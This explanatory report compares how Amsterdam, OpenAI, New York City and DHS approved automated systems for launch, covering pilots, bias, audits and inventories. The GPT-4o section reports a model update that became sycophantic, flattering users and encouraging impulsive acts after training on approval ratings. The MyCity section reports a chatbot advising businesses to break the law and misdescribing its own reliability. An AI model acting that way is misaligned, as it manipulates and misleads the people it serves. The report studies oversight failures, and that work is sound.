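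In a pilot that began in spring 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model while caseworkers reviewed them too. It wanted to test whether the model was unbiased and whether it found problem applications better than caseworkers did. The model was biased again, but in the opposite direction. It now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, as the caseworkers had. Like the kidney model in Toronto, Smart Check failed on new cases after passing tests on old data.

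Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. The journalists report that it flagged more applications than the old process and was no better at finding those that deserved scrutiny. The city reports that the model appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer false alarms, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two may have made different comparisons. The city lost little by stopping if the journalists are right, but if its own account is correct, some applicants have since faced investigations that they would have avoided under the model.

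Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023, although the team had wanted about 12 more months. Earlier that month, Hans de Zwart, a researcher who had advised the city on its AI systems, had recommended stopping because the city had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. The city council accepted the alderman's decision in April 2024.

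### How certain a pilot can be

Groot Wassink stopped because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. No pilot could have given that certainty, because chance alone can produce a gap between groups. If the model wrongly flagged applicants in two groups of 800 at the same underlying rate of about 10%, chance could produce a gap of about three percentage points. De Zwart had also warned that a model could look fair overall and still treat a smaller group unfairly, such as women with a migration background. Smaller groups are harder to check, because chance could produce a gap of about eight points between two groups of 100.

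Another 12 months at the same pace would have roughly halved these margins. A more useful condition would have stated the largest gap the city would accept and how many applications it needed to measure that gap.

The caseworkers did not have to meet the condition. The city went back to a manual process that it had found to be biased against Dutch nationals and women, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". That seems a little harsh, since a city should not replace one biased process with another unless it gains something, but the reasons for refusing the model were also reasons to fix the manual process.

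The public accounts contain little about how staff used the model. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, an employee checked each application after the model labelled it, but the accounts don't show how often employees overrode the label. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### OpenAI overrules its testers

In April 2025, OpenAI approved an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

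*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the approval. Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and separate safety tests. Expert staff spent time talking to the model. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version so that OpenAI could compare their reactions with those of other users.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and did not explicitly report sycophancy. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

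OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the users' ratings and launched because of the ratings. It does not say in its account who made the decision. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

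The ratings were a weak check on this update. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, and believes this contributed to the problem, since people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It then judged the result partly by the same kind of rating in the A/B test. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, even if its answers are bad for people. The testers' opinions were vaguer, but they were a different kind of evidence.

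OpenAI's decision to launch the update looks worse in hindsight than it probably did at the time. Testers may dislike a change of tone that users welcome, and a company that blocked every update that felt slightly off to testers would block many harmless ones. Before launching, OpenAI could have asked the testers for examples and counted how often the model behaved that way in a larger sample of conversations. This would have delayed the launch, but OpenAI has not described any deadline that ruled out a delay.

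Afterwards, OpenAI said that it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch. It would do so even when the only evidence was an indirect measure or testers' opinions, and even when A/B results looked good. It also promised:

- tests for sycophancy as part of the launch process;
- more weight for hands-on testing in the final decision;
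- an early test phase for volunteers before some releases;
- announcements of even minor updates, with their known limitations.

Later releases show at least part of this. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 reported a sycophancy test in which the new model did better than GPT-4o. But a published score does not show that a bad score would have stopped the launch. Better evidence would be an update that users liked but OpenAI held back because of its testers' concerns. The company's account also leaves out how many testers were uneasy, how many users were in the A/B test and how many people acted on the model's bad advice before the withdrawal.

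### New York's chatbot in permanent beta

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in autumn 2023 as part of MyCity, a project to bring the city's online services together. The chatbot was supposed to use more than 2,000 official web pages to answer questions about local rules. The city described the site and its chatbot as still in beta, meaning they were unfinished but open for the public to try (City of New York, 2023).

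Little evidence supported the launch. Matthew Fraser, the city's technology chief, told a council hearing in September 2024 that staff had done substantial testing in-house. Members of the public had also tried the chatbot and commented on its "look and feel", according to citymeetings.nyc's *Future updates and expansion of MyCity's chatbot capabilities* (2024). A month later, another official from the same office could not say what testing the city had done to check accuracy before launch, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Council member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy* (2024).

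The city's auditors eventually received a one-page summary of the 2023 tests. It was too brief to show whether anyone had checked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers, according to the NYC Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025).

None of these accounts names the person who approved the launch or a test result that would have stopped it. In a recording reported in The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), the supplier's co-founder said that the question in conversations with the small business department was always "How do we get to yes?", and that the team worked through concerns without letting them slow the project down.

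In March 2024, The Markup and THE CITY, two news organisations, found that New York City's chatbot was advising businesses to break the law. It said businesses could take a share of workers' tips and refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. Mayor Eric Adams said the city would fix the problems and kept the chatbot online. The city added a warning not to use the answers as professional advice, but when a reporter asked, the chatbot said it could be used for professional business advice.

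A year later, the city extended the chatbot to general questions about government services. When the Comptroller's auditors asked it about business waste, it replied that it had no information, but when they repeated the question, it gave a detailed answer. Small changes in wording, and even writing "nyc" instead of "NYC", also affected its answers. The auditors said this could particularly affect people with learning disabilities or limited English. A usability test with such people might have found the fault before launch.

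The city and its auditors also interpreted the same user feedback in opposite ways. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported that 71% of the ratings were negative. The city preferred a figure of about 2.25%, which is roughly the result of counting every unrated answer as satisfactory.

Neither figure is a good estimate of how many users were dissatisfied. People who rate an answer may be unusually annoyed, and someone who received false advice may not know it. Business owners who wrongly believed they could keep their workers' tips might even have rated the answer highly. To find out how often the answers were wrong, the city would have had to check a random sample of them against the law.

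The city claimed that the chatbot was over 95% accurate. The auditors replied that the city had counted only some of the questions, and that accuracy in August 2025 would have been between 84.8% and 92.7% if it had counted them all. The city disagreed with all seven of the audit's recommendations, including one to test the chatbot systematically for faults, which it said it was already doing. Officials also said they had no plans to take the chatbot out of beta.

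A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, ended the chatbot. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a member of his transition team had read the news coverage and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money. By 4 February 2026 the city had taken it down and posted a notice that the beta test had ended. This was 22 months after the journalists showed that it gave illegal advice, and nobody seems to know how many businesses followed that advice.

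New York City may get a more regular check. A law passed in 2025 requires an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess the tools that city agencies use and handle complaints from the public. The office was due by June 2026, and the budget includes $1.4 million for six staff, but there was no sign of it a month later, according to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026).

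### Face recognition with unfinished tests

US federal agencies must publish an inventory of how they use AI, so the public can see some approvals that would otherwise stay internal. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published its latest full inventory in January 2026. One entry covers Mobile Fortify, a phone app that lets Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers photograph people's faces, fingerprints or identity documents. Systems run by Customs and Border Protection (CBP) compare the images with government records and return possible matches.

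ICE had been using the app since 20 May 2025. Eight months later, the inventory still listed the app's pre-deployment testing as "in-progress", according to DHS AI Explorer's *Mobile Fortify*, which reproduces the entry. The impact assessment, independent review, operator training, fail-safe and appeal process were also unfinished. ICE did have an authorisation to operate, the security approval that a federal system needs.

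Some testing may have been done despite these entries, since memorandum M-25-21 gave ICE until 3 April 2026 to document its safeguards. But a test can't inform the decision to launch once officers are already using the app on the street.

ICE also said that it had not trained, tested or evaluated the matching models, because CBP owns them. CBP may well be the right agency to measure how often the models find the right person. But those measurements don't cover how ICE officers treat doubtful matches, which will go untested unless ICE tests its own officers.

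ICE has called the results of its facial recognition app a "definitive" determination of someone's immigration status, according to 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. The article describes testimony from a CBP official about a woman whom officers scanned during a raid. The app returned two different names, both wrong. The contradiction could have alerted the officers, but a single wrong name would have given them no such warning, and officers who think a result is definitive have little reason to question it.

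One case is not enough to calculate an error rate, and DHS has not published one in the inventory. WIRED reported, in an article excerpted in beSpacific's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are*, that ICE has used the app more than 100,000 times by one estimate. If 1% of those scans had identified the wrong person, there would have been about 1,000 errors. WIRED also reported, based on records it reviewed, that the app is not designed to reliably identify people in the street and that DHS approved it only after abandoning its own privacy rules.

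DHS justifies the app by saying that officers in the field have limited information and would otherwise have to search several separate systems. In a June 2026 update to the inventory, it said that sufficient monitoring protocols were now in place. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the update gives no results from the monitoring. It also reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, found that the January inventory contained the required information. That finding shows only that DHS filled in the form, so the app could still be inaccurate.

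### Human review as grounds for an exemption

DHS classed Mobile Fortify as high-impact, so the strictest rules apply to it. The January inventory listed 51 high-impact uses and another 46 that M-25-21 presumes to be high-impact but that DHS decided were not, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). DHS therefore exempted nearly half of these 97 uses.

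For most of them, DHS argues that the tools only support decisions its staff make, so their output does not meet the high-impact class's requirement of being "a principal basis" for those decisions. One example is ELITE, a Palantir tool that extracts addresses from records such as warrants. DHS says officers review and validate the leads before deciding what to do.

Froude (2026), an analyst at the legal organisation Democracy Forward, rejects this reasoning in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*. Froude argues that officers cannot unsee an output and often cannot tell what the system left out, so their decision depends on the output even if they believe they are judging independently. But Froude goes too far in writing that DHS has declined to class its immigration enforcement tools as high-impact. DHS gave that label to 35 law-enforcement uses, according to Nextgov's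 *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

The objection is strong for DHS's surveillance towers, which alert border agents when they detect a person. DHS exempted the towers because the AI only reports that something it can recognise is present. But agents cannot watch the whole border, and they go where the system detects people. Even if an agent checks every image, the system largely determines whom agents meet.

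It is weaker for ELITE, at least as DHS describes the tool, because an officer can compare an address with the warrant it came from. DHS could find out whether officers do this by planting some wrong addresses in a training exercise.

The argument predates the current rules. According to Just Security, DHS classed tools that extract information from phones and emails as not affecting people's rights under the previous administration's system, because a person reviews the output.

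An exemption also reduces what the public can see. *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (FedScoop, 2026) reports that in DHS's July update, CBP moved an identity app for travellers out of the high-impact class without giving a reason and deleted the risk information it had published in January. It also reports that ICE deleted the risk information for a licence-plate tool, in operation since September 2025, and moved the tool back to pilot status, which can exempt a tool from the minimum safeguards.

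Some of the changes were improvements. DHS filled in the safeguards for most high-impact uses and reclassified an airport security tool as high-impact. ICE retired Hurricane Score, a tool that had rated since 2019 how likely people were to abscond during their immigration cases. DHS did not say whether poor results led to the retirement, so it is unclear whether ICE rejected the tool based on evidence or was just retiring an old product.

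### Did agencies meet the deadline?

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet M-25-21's April 2026 deadline for high-impact AI. Some had met the requirements, others had reclassified uses or still had work to finish, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline altogether.

The clearest audit is of the Department of Agriculture, whose inspector general (USDA OIG, 2026) found that it had put AI adoption ahead of cybersecurity and governance. The inspector general recommended new controls to ensure the department carries out high-impact assessments. The department missed the April deadline for minimum safeguards, according to FedManager's *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps*.

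The auditors also found that 73 of 82 AI uses had no authorisation to operate, according to ExecutiveGov. This is mainly a security failing, and some of the 82 may still have been in development. But an organisation that doesn't notice missing security approvals probably won't notice when user testing has been skipped.

The auditors warned that self-reporting can create a false sense of security. Agencies' AI inventories have the same weakness. An earlier audit of DHS found that the department had left 66 AI uses out of its public inventory without a formal justification. GAO found in 2026 that the US tax agency's inventory omitted tools for building criminal cases. The Small Business Administration did not comply with the inventory law until spring 2026, although it had used AI since at least 2021, according to FedScoop.

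California's state agencies must report their high-risk automated systems every year. They reported none in 2025 and six in 2026. *California admits using high-risk AI* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the six include systems the state had failed to report the year before, so not all of them were new. Anyone who relied on the 2025 list would have wrongly concluded that there was nothing to review.

Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE have not met even the administration's own minimal transparency standards. More complete inventory entries would help, but the Mobile Fortify case suggests that they would not be enough. An entry of "Testing complete" would be more useful if the agency also had to publish the number of users tested, the errors they made and the result that would have stopped the launch.

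### How the decisions compare

| | Smart Check | GPT-4o update | MyCity chatbot | Mobile Fortify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping criteria before launch | Two criteria, with no known numerical limits | For some safety risks, but not for sycophancy | None known | Federal safeguards, with a deadline after launch |
| Independence of the approver | An elected politician in charge of welfare, with outside advice | The company itself | City officials | Officials in the department, with the independent review unfinished |
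| Could evidence from users block release? | The clients' council could only advise, but the pilot results could stop it | Users' approval outweighed testers' doubts | No sign that it could | User feedback and appeals were unfinished |

Of the four, only Amsterdam tried its system on a limited number of cases with a stated test of success and a politician willing to accept failure. Its criteria were imprecise but were set before the results came in, so the team could not easily reinterpret a biased model as a success. OpenAI had firm criteria for some dangers but not for sycophancy. New York kept its chatbot in beta indefinitely, so the city never had to decide whether it was good enough.

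None of the approvers was fully independent. Groot Wassink ran the service that stood to benefit, but he answered to an elected council and had heard from a critic who knew the project well. New York's Comptroller was more independent of the chatbot's owners, but the audit came more than two years after launch and could only make recommendations. Mobile Fortify's independent review was still unfinished eight months after officers began using the app.

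"Evidence from users" also meant different things in different places. OpenAI and New York both asked people whether they liked the product, and in both cases favourable opinions hid serious faults. Amsterdam asked the people its model would be used to assess, and they identified the risk of discrimination more than a year before the pilot. None of the four organisations has published a test of how often its users or staff caught the system's errors.

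Four cases are too few to show how common each outcome is, and they are not a fair sample. Journalists investigate systems that go wrong. If a council finds a fault in a user test, fixes it and launches a useful tool, newspapers rarely report it, and a team that drops a bad idea after a week of testing may leave no public record. Much of what critics know about Smart Check and the GPT-4o update also comes from material that Amsterdam and OpenAI chose to release. An organisation that kept its approval records private could look better because nobody can examine them.
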